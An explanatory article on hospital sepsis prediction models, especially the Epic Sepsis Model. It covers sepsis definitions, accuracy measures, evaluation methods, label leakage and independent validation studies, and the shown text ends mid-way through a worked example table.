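# Hospital prediction models that clinicians outperformed: sepsis alerts and other deployed risk scores

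## How hospital risk scores work and how they are compared with clinicians

A clinical prediction model, or risk score, is a formula or program that uses a patient's recorded data to estimate or rank the risk of some outcome. Hospitals use risk scores to identify patients who may have sepsis (a life-threatening complication of infection), those on a ward who are getting worse, and those who will need a lot of care in the coming year. Some scores are short enough for a nurse to add up on paper. Others run inside the electronic health record, recalculate every few minutes and set off an alert when the score is high enough. The best-known of these is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the company Epic sells with its record system.

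Doctors and nurses judge the same risks without a scoring rule, and this overall judgment is usually called gestalt. Comparing gestalt with a score is difficult, mostly because sepsis has no definitive test and because a score that updates all day can be evaluated in more than one way.

### From past records to an alert

Developers start with the records of past patients, often hundreds of thousands of hospital visits. From each record they take predictors, the facts that will be available when the score runs: age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results, existing diagnoses, medicines. They also attach a label to each visit, a yes or no for whether the outcome happened. A fitting procedure then searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the predictors. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the formula is a weighted sum inside a curve that keeps the result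 between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a predictor and each b is its fitted weight. A tree-based model instead adds up the results of many small decision trees, each made of yes-or-no splits such as "pulse above 100". This lets a fast pulse affect the score more in one patient than in another, but nobody can read the formula at a glance.

To turn a risk score into an alert, someone has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who have the outcome but also interrupts staff more often about patients who do not. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, that the second version of Epic's model produces a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. An alert appears once the score passes a threshold that each health system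 chooses, usually after a local test. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis.

External validation means testing the finished formula on patients from places or times not used to build it. Hospitals often do this in silent mode, in which the software calculates and stores scores for current patients without showing them to staff.

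### Sepsis and its three computable definitions

A risk score can be no better than the label it predicts, and sepsis is hard to label. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) gives the current international definition, which is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection. No blood test or scan can establish whether a patient has it. Laboratories find a microbe in only 30% to 40% of cases, and Singer and colleagues accept that people counting cases will have to rely on proxies such as the start of antibiotics.

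To identify sepsis, researchers check patients' records for cultures, antibiotic orders and worsening organ function. Three sets of rules let a computer turn these signs into a yes-or-no label, and also set a "time zero", the moment at which sepsis officially begins. Because clinicians decide whether to take cultures and order antibiotics, the label partly reflects what they suspected at the time. The last column of the table gives the rule that Dutta and colleagues used.

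| Definition | Main use | Evidence of infection | Evidence of organ dysfunction | Time zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model building | Body-fluid culture plus antibiotics | Rise of 2 or more points in SOFA, a scale that grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 | Earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic |
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting by US hospitals to Medicare | Note of suspected infection, plus at least two abnormal signs among temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white-cell count | At least one sign of organ dysfunction | Abnormal signs together with organ dysfunction |
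| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Blood culture plus four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient dies or leaves) | Treatment with vasopressors or a ventilator, or set changes in laboratory values | Earliest qualifying culture, antibiotic or organ dysfunction |

The rules also set time windows. Under Sepsis-3, the antibiotic must follow within 72 hours if the culture comes first, and the culture must follow within 24 hours if the antibiotic comes first. The organ dysfunction must occur between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

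Whether an alert counts as early depends on how time zero is defined. In the nine hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, the median time from arrival to time zero was 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3, 5.8 hours under SEP-1 and 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event. An alert three hours after arrival would be early for the typical Sepsis-3 patient and late for the typical Adult Sepsis Event patient. CHA's *Identifying Time Zero* (2019), a hospital association handout, lists another definition, from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international guideline group. For a patient who arrives with sepsis, that definition sets time zero at triage in the emergency department, so an alert cannot be early.

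Studies that share a definition of sepsis can still set its onset at different times, as three studies using Sepsis-3 did. Dutta and colleagues set onset at the first culture or antibiotic. Tuttle and colleagues set it at the point when the record showed all of a culture order, an antibiotic order and a worsening on a shorter bedside scale. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues set it at the rise in SOFA score in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a study of intensive care patients in Berlin. They had no culture results, so they inferred infection from three days of antibiotics.

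Human reviewers often disagree about sepsis time zero. The official SEP-1 measure also accepts a clinician's written note of severe sepsis as time zero, and otherwise requires all the criteria to appear within six hours of each other, so somebody has to read the chart. In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, Rhee, Brown and colleagues had three reviewers do this for 80 cases, and the reviewers agreed on time zero in 29.

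### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the alert flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, and moving it to improve one worsens the other.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a score's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a hospital cannot use it to determine how many alerts staff will get or how many will be right.

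For that a hospital needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or develop the outcome. It depends heavily on how common the outcome is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

An alert's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are correct, depends on how common the outcome is, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, and 10% of a hospital's 1,000 patients have the outcome. The alert flags 60 of the 100 patients who have it and 90 of the 900 who do not, so 60 of its 150 alerts are correct, a PPV of 40%. At a second hospital with 1,000 patients, only 2% have the outcome. There the alert flags 12 of the 20 patients who have it and 98 of the 980 who do not, so 12 of its 110 alerts are correct,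 a PPV of about 11%.

Real figures are much like those of the second hospital. Tuttle and colleagues found a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% in a setting where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. The PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

Researchers like the AUROC partly because prevalence alone does not change it, but the mix of patients does. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the score had an AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 across all 198,494 hospital visits. In 68% of those visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. It is easy to distinguish a septic inpatient from someone with a sprained wrist. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where the doubtful cases are, the AUROC was 0.75. A doctor's AUROC from one group of patients therefore cannot be compared with a score's AUROC from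 another, even within the same hospital.

A score's measured performance also depends on the definition of sepsis. On the same visits, the same score had an AUROC of 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC even though the developers had trained the score on Sepsis-3. But SEP-1 was also the rarest outcome, at 1.2% of visits compared with 2.9% for Sepsis-3, and its PPV was lower (6.8% compared with 11.4%) at the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

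The definitions also misclassify some patients. According to a 2025 review, *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance*, the Adult Sepsis Event has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% for sepsis. Some of a score's apparent misses and false alarms will therefore be mistakes in the label.

### One score per stay or every score

A model that runs every 15 minutes produces 288 scores for a patient who spends three days in hospital. A stay-level evaluation uses one of those scores, normally the highest, and checks whether patients with sepsis scored higher than patients without it. A prediction-level evaluation uses every score and checks whether sepsis followed each one within a set time.

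Tuttle and colleagues calculated both stay-level and prediction-level figures for the same 31,951 stays. For the stay-level figure, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86. For the prediction-level figure, they went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked for sepsis in the next eight. The average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

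A hypothetical patient's score might cross the threshold on Monday, drop back, and cross it again on Thursday, five hours before she develops sepsis. At the stay level, only Thursday's alert counts, so her stay is scored as a correct prediction. Prediction-level evaluation also includes Monday's alerts, which staff had to answer, and counts them as false because no sepsis followed within eight hours. The hours examined at the stay level also depend on when sepsis began, which nobody at the bedside knows in advance. Short stays add to the effect because patients without sepsis, who stayed a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with it, had little time to reach a high peak score.

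Stay-level figures can also understate a model's performance. When Do and colleagues ran a similar comparison on intensive care patients in Berlin, the peak score gave about the same AUROC as judging every hour. Patients without sepsis had long series of scores, and the more scores a patient has, the higher the maximum will be by chance alone. When the researchers cut those series to match the time that septic patients took to reach onset, the peak-score AUROC rose by 0.08. Whether the peak score overstates or understates performance therefore depends on which group stays longer.

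The gap between stay-level and prediction-level figures also varies. For Sepsis-3 within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 by stay and 0.84 by prediction, a much smaller drop than Tuttle and colleagues found at Tufts Medicine. The comparison is not exact, because the Tufts study used the model as Epic supplies it and Dutta and colleagues used a version trained on the hospitals' own data. When an alert interrupts people all day, the prediction-level figure is closer to what they experience, but it also depends on arbitrary choices, chiefly how far ahead to look.

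### Shift, proxy labels and leakage

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it meets in use. For example, a score might be built at a hospital that measures lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, only in very sick patients, so having any lactate result raises a patient's score. At a second hospital that measures lactate in every patient on arrival, the score could flag half the emergency department. Do and colleagues tested a model that had an AUROC of 0.84 on patients from the US database that supplied its training data. When they ran it in Berlin, its AUROC was 0.67. The drop may partly reflect a change in how infection was defined, because the Berlin team had to use a different definition.

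A proxy label is a recorded quantity, such as a billing code or a cost, that developers use in training in place of the outcome that matters. For example, the doctor of a woman with pneumonia and failing kidneys may never write the word "sepsis". The billing department then enters no sepsis code, her record goes into the training data as a "no", and training lowers the scores of patients like her. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) reports that sepsis labels from billing codes have high specificity and low sensitivity, meaning that few patients without sepsis get the code, and many with sepsis do not.

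Label leakage is a model's use of information that exists only because clinicians already suspect or are treating the outcome. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. The model uses antibiotics as a predictor, so its score rises and triggers an alert at 2:15, and the patient meets the last criterion for sepsis at 4:00. An evaluation would count the alert as correct and nearly two hours early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. Sepsis models are especially prone to leakage because the usual sepsis labels require cultures and antibiotics. One way to check for leakage is to discard every score calculated after the first order for cultures or antibiotics and measure the accuracy of the remaining scores.

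### Four questions about clinicians and scores

"Doctors did better than the score" can be an answer to four different questions, and each needs its own data.

The simplest comparison tests whether clinicians or the score rank patients better by risk. Researchers ask clinicians to estimate each patient's risk, say from 0 to 100, before they see the score and before anyone knows the outcome, and record the score for the same patients at the same moment. They then calculate an AUROC for each against the same label. If the clinicians answer only yes or no, their answers give a single pair of sensitivity and specificity, and the fair test is to set the score's threshold to the same specificity. Suppose doctors catch 70 of 100 septic patients and wrongly suspect 10% of the rest, while the score, set to the same 10%, catches 60. The doctors did better at that threshold, even if the score has a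 respectable AUROC. These studies are laborious, so many researchers instead compare the time of the alert with the time of the clinicians' orders. That evidence is indirect because nobody asked the clinicians what they thought.

Clinicians can rank patients by risk less accurately than a score does and still add information to it. For example, if forty patients all have a score of 30, and the ten a nurse is worried about develop sepsis far more often than the other thirty, her worry reflects something missing from the recorded data, perhaps the colour of a patient's skin or a change since yesterday. Testing for this again requires judgments and scores on the same patients, but the analysis is different. The researcher fits one model on the score alone and another on the score plus the judgment, then checks whether the second predicts better on new patients.

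An override is a decision by a clinician or other expert to depart from what the prediction recommends. Experts who know something useful may still not improve decisions by overriding. The nurse might be right about those ten patients and then overrule the score for a hundred others on a hunch. A study of overrides needs the recommendation, the actual decision and some way to learn what would have happened under the alternative, but information about the alternative is usually missing. If a score recommends sending a patient home and the doctor admits him, nobody finds out how he would have done at home. Researchers get round this by randomly assigning who may override, or by finding cases in which the outcome is known whatever the decision was.

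A hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert needs to know whether patients do better when the team treating them has it. Accuracy measured in silent mode doesn't show this. An alert can be very accurate and still change nothing, because the patients it flags are already on antibiotics. A mediocre alert may help if it prompts a nurse to check a patient nobody has seen since the morning. Testing this means comparing deaths, organ failure and time to treatment between patients treated with and without the alert, preferably with wards or patients assigned at random. Dutta and colleagues point out that researchers have reported thousands of sepsis prediction models, but that relatively few studies have shown any clinical impact.

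## The first Epic Sepsis Model in independent tests

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals later used it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that it ranked their patients much less accurately than Epic's own figures had suggested. Results from later tests at other hospitals varied widely, and most were below Epic's. Nobody in these studies asked doctors or nurses to estimate a patient's risk, so the evidence about clinicians comes from when they ordered cultures and antibiotics.

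### Design and Epic's own figures

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It uses the weighted sum given earlier, but the fitting procedure penalizes large weights. This pushes the weights of unhelpful predictors towards zero and makes the formula less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Dutta and colleagues describe the weights as static, so every hospital used the same formula however much its patients differed from those in the training data. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended an alert threshold between 5 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 100.

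*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic developed the model using 405,000 patient encounters from three health care organizations between 2013 and 2015. The predictors covered demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures. They included orders for common antibiotics, so the score can rise because a doctor has started to treat an infection.

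Epic labeled an encounter as sepsis if it carried a sepsis code under ICD-9, the diagnosis coding system that US hospitals then used for billing. Such a code covers a whole stay and does not show when sepsis began, so Epic needed a separate rule for onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic set onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

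Epic's documentation, which only subscribing institutions can open, gives an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, note that Epic published no single best estimate.

### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran the test that drew attention to the model and reported it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used records from 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis with a composite of two rules. One was the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The other required a diagnosis code together with two abnormal signs and one sign of organ dysfunction, all within six hours.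 By these rules, 2,552 of the hospitalizations (6.6%) involved sepsis. The researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

The AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64), midway between chance and the bottom of Epic's range. Calibration, the match between predicted risk and the observed frequency of sepsis, was also poor.

The researchers then set the alert at a score of 6, inside Epic's recommended range. It went off in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. Scaled to 1,000 admissions, the results look like this:

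| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The alert missed two of every three patients with sepsis, and seven of every eight alerts were false. Singh pointed out that staff would need to assess about eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. No other threshold would have reduced both kinds of error.

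### What the alert added to usual care

Doctors and nurses already look for sepsis, so the alert would not have helped every patient it flagged. Wong and colleagues therefore checked when each patient had received antibiotics. The alert flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics in time, or 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Some press coverage incorrectly described the 7% as a share of the patients whom clinicians had missed, which is a smaller group.

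The alert flagged 843 patients with sepsis in total, but 660 of them received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 amount to about five per 1,000 admissions, and the hospital would have had to deal with roughly 38 alerts for each of them. At most, these 183 patients could have gained from faster antibiotics, because a patient would benefit only if staff acted on the alert and the earlier dose made a difference.

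The researchers took this result as a sign that the model had low sensitivity compared with clinical practice. It is good evidence that the alert added little at Michigan, but it does not establish that Michigan's clinicians judged sepsis risk better than the model did, because the time of an antibiotic order only roughly indicates what a doctor thought. A doctor may order antibiotics for pneumonia without considering sepsis, or suspect sepsis but wait an hour for a test result before ordering them.

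The calculation also leaves out the clinicians' false alarms. If doctors had given antibiotics to every patient on arrival, the alert would have added nothing, and the doctors would have looked perfect without exercising any judgment.

The label also favours clinicians. A patient whose sepsis nobody on the ward recognized would probably not get the cultures and antibiotics that the surveillance definition requires, so her case would not count against the staff.

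### Epic's reply and the argument about definitions

Epic disputed the findings in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration and skipped the local analysis and tuning that should come before an alert goes live. It also said their threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but that attending physicians and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms.

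Hospitals need to choose their own thresholds, and Epic is right that different staff can reasonably want different ones. In Schertz and colleagues' figures from five hospitals in North Carolina, the alert flagged 38% of patients without sepsis at a threshold of 6 and 19% at a threshold of 10, but sensitivity over the whole admission fell from 92% to 78%. At Michigan, the alert missed 67% of patients with sepsis at a threshold of 6, and a higher threshold would have missed more. The AUROC of 0.63 there covers all thresholds, so choosing a different one wouldn't change it.

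Epic also pointed to the 183 patients, whom it described as people "who otherwise might have been missed". In its view, the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognize. The Michigan researchers had used the same number as evidence against the model. Which interpretation is right depends on whether finding five such patients per 1,000 admissions justifies 181 alerts, and neither side had measured what happens to patients when staff receive those alerts. Epic cited earlier research in which the model had predicted sepsis accurately, and Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* mentions that some hospitals had reported success with it.

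The disagreement about accuracy is mostly about what counts as sepsis and when it began. Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis. The definition used billing codes, which are a poor guide to who had sepsis because hospitals and departments bill differently. It also set onset at the time a clinician intervened, so Epic trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

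The timing matters because of label leakage. If an evaluation includes scores from around the time of a clinician's order, a rise in the score that the order may have caused counts as predictive success. Epic's figures can be accurate for that kind of evaluation, but a hospital that wants an early warning needs to know how well the model predicts sepsis before the order. When Michigan researchers later restricted the data to the period before treatment or tests, the model did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

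Differences in sepsis definition and timing may not explain the entire drop from Epic's range to 0.63. The patients also differed, and the Michigan study cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the new definition.

### Why results differed between hospitals

Michigan Medicine is an academic centre that treats many very sick people, so its result might not apply to an ordinary community hospital. Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, looked at the same model in nine hospitals of one network. They used more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from them:

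| Hospital | Encounters | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The same formula was moderately useful in some of the nine and close to guessing in others. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common, where more patients had several illnesses, and where more had cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. A woman on chemotherapy, for example, may have a fast pulse, an abnormal white-cell count and failing kidneys without any infection.

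This explanation is plausible and fits the lower AUROC that Dutta and colleagues found among admitted patients. But the comparison covers only nine hospitals, and the link with the sepsis rate depends heavily on hospitals A and B. The link is weak among the other seven. Hospital E had the highest sepsis rate of the seven and an AUROC of 0.70, while hospital H had a lower rate and an AUROC of only 0.60. Something else must have affected the AUROC at H, perhaps its mix of illnesses or the way its staff record data.

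The researchers concluded that models of this kind may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may be rarer. But these hospitals would not necessarily have fewer false alerts per true alert, because a better AUROC may offset only part of the effect of rarer sepsis.

### Timing against simple checklists and in emergency departments

Hospitals had simpler ways to screen for sepsis long before Epic's model, so the model has to improve on them. Schertz and colleagues compared it with three such tools in 60,507 admissions to the five North Carolina hospitals between June 2019 and December 2020. SIRS counts abnormalities in temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white-cell count, the same four signs that appear in the SEP-1 definition. qSOFA checks breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness at the bedside, and the full SOFA scale measures organ function. Sepsis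 occurred in 1,663 admissions, or 2.7%, including 339 with COVID-19.

To judge timing, the researchers set time zero at 15 minutes before a clinician first ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. They chose this point to exclude the effect of antibiotic orders, which raise the Epic score by an unknown amount. The timing columns below cover the 1,324 sepsis admissions that met the surveillance definition.

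| Tool and threshold | Sensitivity, whole admission | Specificity, whole admission | Positive by time zero | Median time to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic score, 8 or more | 85% | 73% | 19.7% | 68 minutes after time zero |
| SIRS, 2 or more | 95% | 42% | 43.3% | 7 minutes after |
| qSOFA, 2 or more | 83% | 69% | 24.8% | 74 minutes after |
| SOFA, rise of 2 or more | 97% | 43% | 37.3% | 28 minutes after |

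Over a whole admission, the Epic score had the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. The average of the two was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for qSOFA, 0.70 for SOFA and 0.68 for SIRS. The lead over qSOFA is small for a model with many more inputs. Timing helps explain why sensitivity was 85% in North Carolina but 33% at Michigan. Most of the patients in North Carolina reached a score of 8 only after their clinicians had started to act. Fewer than one in five had reached it by time zero, and the Michigan researchers had left out the later scores.

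SIRS was earlier but not necessarily a better alarm, because it was also positive in 58% of patients without sepsis. A rule that flags so many patients will often flag those with sepsis early. Comparing the tools at thresholds with the same false-alarm rate would have been fairer. Four of the five hospitals also had a live SIRS alert in the emergency department. Some doctors may have ordered antibiotics because of it, which would place the SIRS result before time zero and make SIRS look more timely than it would have been without the alert.

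The study also gives indirect evidence on how the model compares with clinicians. Fifteen minutes before the clinician's first order, the score had not yet reached 8 in about 80% of the sepsis admissions. As at Michigan, the sepsis label required cultures and antibiotics, so clinicians had acted in every case counted as sepsis. The study did not examine how often they gave antibiotics to patients without sepsis.

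In an emergency department, a score has even less time to flag sepsis before staff recognize it. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. They used the Sepsis-3 definition and dated onset from the 2-point rise in SOFA. The alert was live at a threshold of 6 and interrupted doctors or nurses only when they opened the patient's chart. It appeared in 7,183 visits, about 5%.

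When the researchers looked for sepsis within six hours of the alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and the positive predictive value was 7.6%. When they counted sepsis at any time during the hospital stay, these rose to about 42% and 31%. The six-hour sensitivity is, if anything, too high, because the researchers treated 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, but not within the six-hour window, as though they did not have sepsis. Of all 5,433 patients with sepsis, only 550 (10%) developed it within six hours after an alert.

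Among the 2,253 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the median lead time was zero minutes, and half got the alert only after sepsis had begun. Ostermayer and colleagues inferred that many clinicians were treating sepsis without help from the alert. Because the alert was live, it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis requires, which would make it look more accurate than it was.

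They offer two reasons for the poor result but tested neither. One is that most of their patients were Hispanic or Black and had low incomes, and so probably differed from the patients in Epic's training data. The other is the training label, which they describe as based on lactate values, whereas Singh and Schertz and colleagues describe it as based on billing codes.

Ostermayer and colleagues also argue that proving a prediction model adds value requires testing it against unaided clinicians, and that a model should be more accurate than the physician if it is to improve care. The second requirement is too strict, since a score that ranks patients less well than a doctor could still flag a few the doctor overlooked. The first point applies to every study in this section, because none recorded what clinicians thought before seeing a score.

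### Alert volume during COVID-19

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against alert counts, using scores from four health systems in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

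Three weeks before each hospital's first COVID-19 case, an average of 953 patients a day triggered an alert, or 9% of the 10,159 patients in the 24 hospitals. Three weeks after the first case, 1,363 patients a day triggered one, or 21% of 6,634. Alerts had risen by 43% while the number of patients had dropped by 35%. Two weeks later, there were about 1,500 alerts a day. The rise was clearest at the larger hospitals, while the change at smaller ones varied.

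Part of this happened because hospitals cancelled planned operations. Healthier patients stayed at home, so those in hospital were sicker on average. That would raise the percentage of patients with an alert even if the model and the disease had not changed. Cancellations would not raise the total number of alerts, so the newly admitted patients must have scored high.

The researchers raise dataset shift as a possible cause of the extra alerts, citing a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Epic had trained the model on patients from 2013 to 2015, none of whom had COVID-19. But the study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show that the extra alerts were wrong. Many patients with severe COVID-19 had failing organs and an infection, which meets the definition of sepsis. Even an accurate alert could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals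 had designed their response around bacterial sepsis and their staff were already stretched. Michigan's nurses noticed the change before any analysis of it was published, and the hospital could act on their reports because it could turn the alert off quickly.

### Pooled results and continued use

Patel and colleagues combined the published AUROCs for version 1 in a March 2026 meta-analysis. Across 922,754 encounters, the pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). That interval is entirely below Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83, and none of the eleven individual results reached 0.76.

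The evidence is narrow despite the large number of encounters, because it comes from only three studies. Nine of the eleven results come from the hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied, and the other two come from the University of Michigan. The review does not include North Carolina or Houston because it required an AUROC, which neither Schertz and colleagues nor Ostermayer and colleagues reported. The results also varied far more than chance would produce, and the review attributes 99.7% of the variation to real differences between sites. The average of 0.65 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular hospital.

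The model did better in some tests outside the meta-analysis. Tuttle and colleagues cite external validations with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), version 1 ran silently alongside its replacement in four health systems and had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The top of that range is as high as any Epic had reported. These four systems also counted people who went home from the emergency department, which probably raised the AUROCs. At a threshold that caught 60% of patients with sepsis, the positive predictive value was between 7% and 14%, so even the best of the four would have had about six false alerts for each true one.

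Many hospitals kept version 1 after these results came out. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 health care organizations were running it in May 2025, compared with 78 on the revised version. By Epic's count, more than 100 were still using version 1 in August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without first testing them on their own patients. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before letting it alert anyone. A silent trial would have been especially worthwhile for version 1, since the same formula could have an AUROC of 0.72 at one hospital and 0.54 at another in the same network.

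## What the sepsis model knew before clinicians acted

A sepsis alert gives an early warning only if it arrives before clinicians recognize the problem. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the first Epic Sepsis Model did this at the University of Michigan. They measured its accuracy three times on the same hospital stays, discarding more of the late scores each time, and the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62 and then to 0.47. Part of the fall is probably because the model uses clinicians' own orders as inputs. The rest comes from predicting earlier with less data, and from comparing patients the model scored for very different lengths of time.

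### Three cut-offs on the same stays

The study covered 77,582 adult hospitalizations between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. It combined the same two sepsis definitions as the 2021 Michigan test. The researchers excluded patients who arrived with sepsis and those who met the criteria or received treatment before anyone recorded their vital signs.

The researchers then looked for orders that suggest a clinician is considering sepsis: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate measurement or a blood culture. For each stay, they took the highest score before a cut-off time, and they calculated the AUROC from these scores. They also counted the patients who had reached a score of 6, Michigan's alert threshold.

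| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Patients without sepsis flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | 21% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 22% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 19% |

The last column is calculated from the others, and rounding could shift it by about two points. The alert flagged roughly a fifth of the patients without sepsis at every cut-off. About 3,000 of the 3,766 patients with sepsis reached a score of 6 at some point in their stay, but only about 750 did so before a clinician placed one of the orders. At that stage the PPV was 5%, almost the same as the 4.9% expected from picking patients at random.

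Clinicians placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria in 3,193 cases (84.8%). Lactate was the first order in 47% of cases, antibiotics in 24% and blood cultures in 20%. Among patients who had these orders, clinicians ordered antibiotics a median of 55 minutes before the patient met the criteria, cultures 46 minutes before and lactate 43 minutes before.

The 84.8% does not measure how well clinicians recognize sepsis, because the study does not report how often they placed the same orders for patients who never developed it. Kamran and colleagues also note that the SEP-1 quality measure gives US hospitals a reason to start sepsis treatment early.

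The middle AUROC of 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from the 2021 Michigan test. Kamran and colleagues say that test used scores from before sepsis onset, and that other institutions had found strong performance when they counted every score in a stay. Some of the spread in published results for version 1 may therefore come from when each study stopped counting scores.

A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, misreports these figures. It says the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, and that this fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis. But 0.87 was the AUROC, and the alert caught 79% of cases. The lower figure is for the period before patients met the criteria, when most of their clinicians had already ordered something.

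### How an order raises the score

Antibiotic orders are one input to version 1's weighted sum. Suppose, for illustration, that this input has a weight of 0.7. In a logistic regression, switching it from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of the outcome by e^0.7, or about 2. If the score is a percentage risk, a patient at 4 goes to nearly 8 as soon as the doctor orders antibiotics, even if nothing about her body has changed. An invented patient shows how this affects an evaluation:

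| Time | Event | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | A 70-year-old woman arrives on the ward with abdominal pain | 3 |
| 15:00 | A nurse finds her confused, with a fast pulse | 4 |
| 15:10 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders lactate and blood cultures | 4 |
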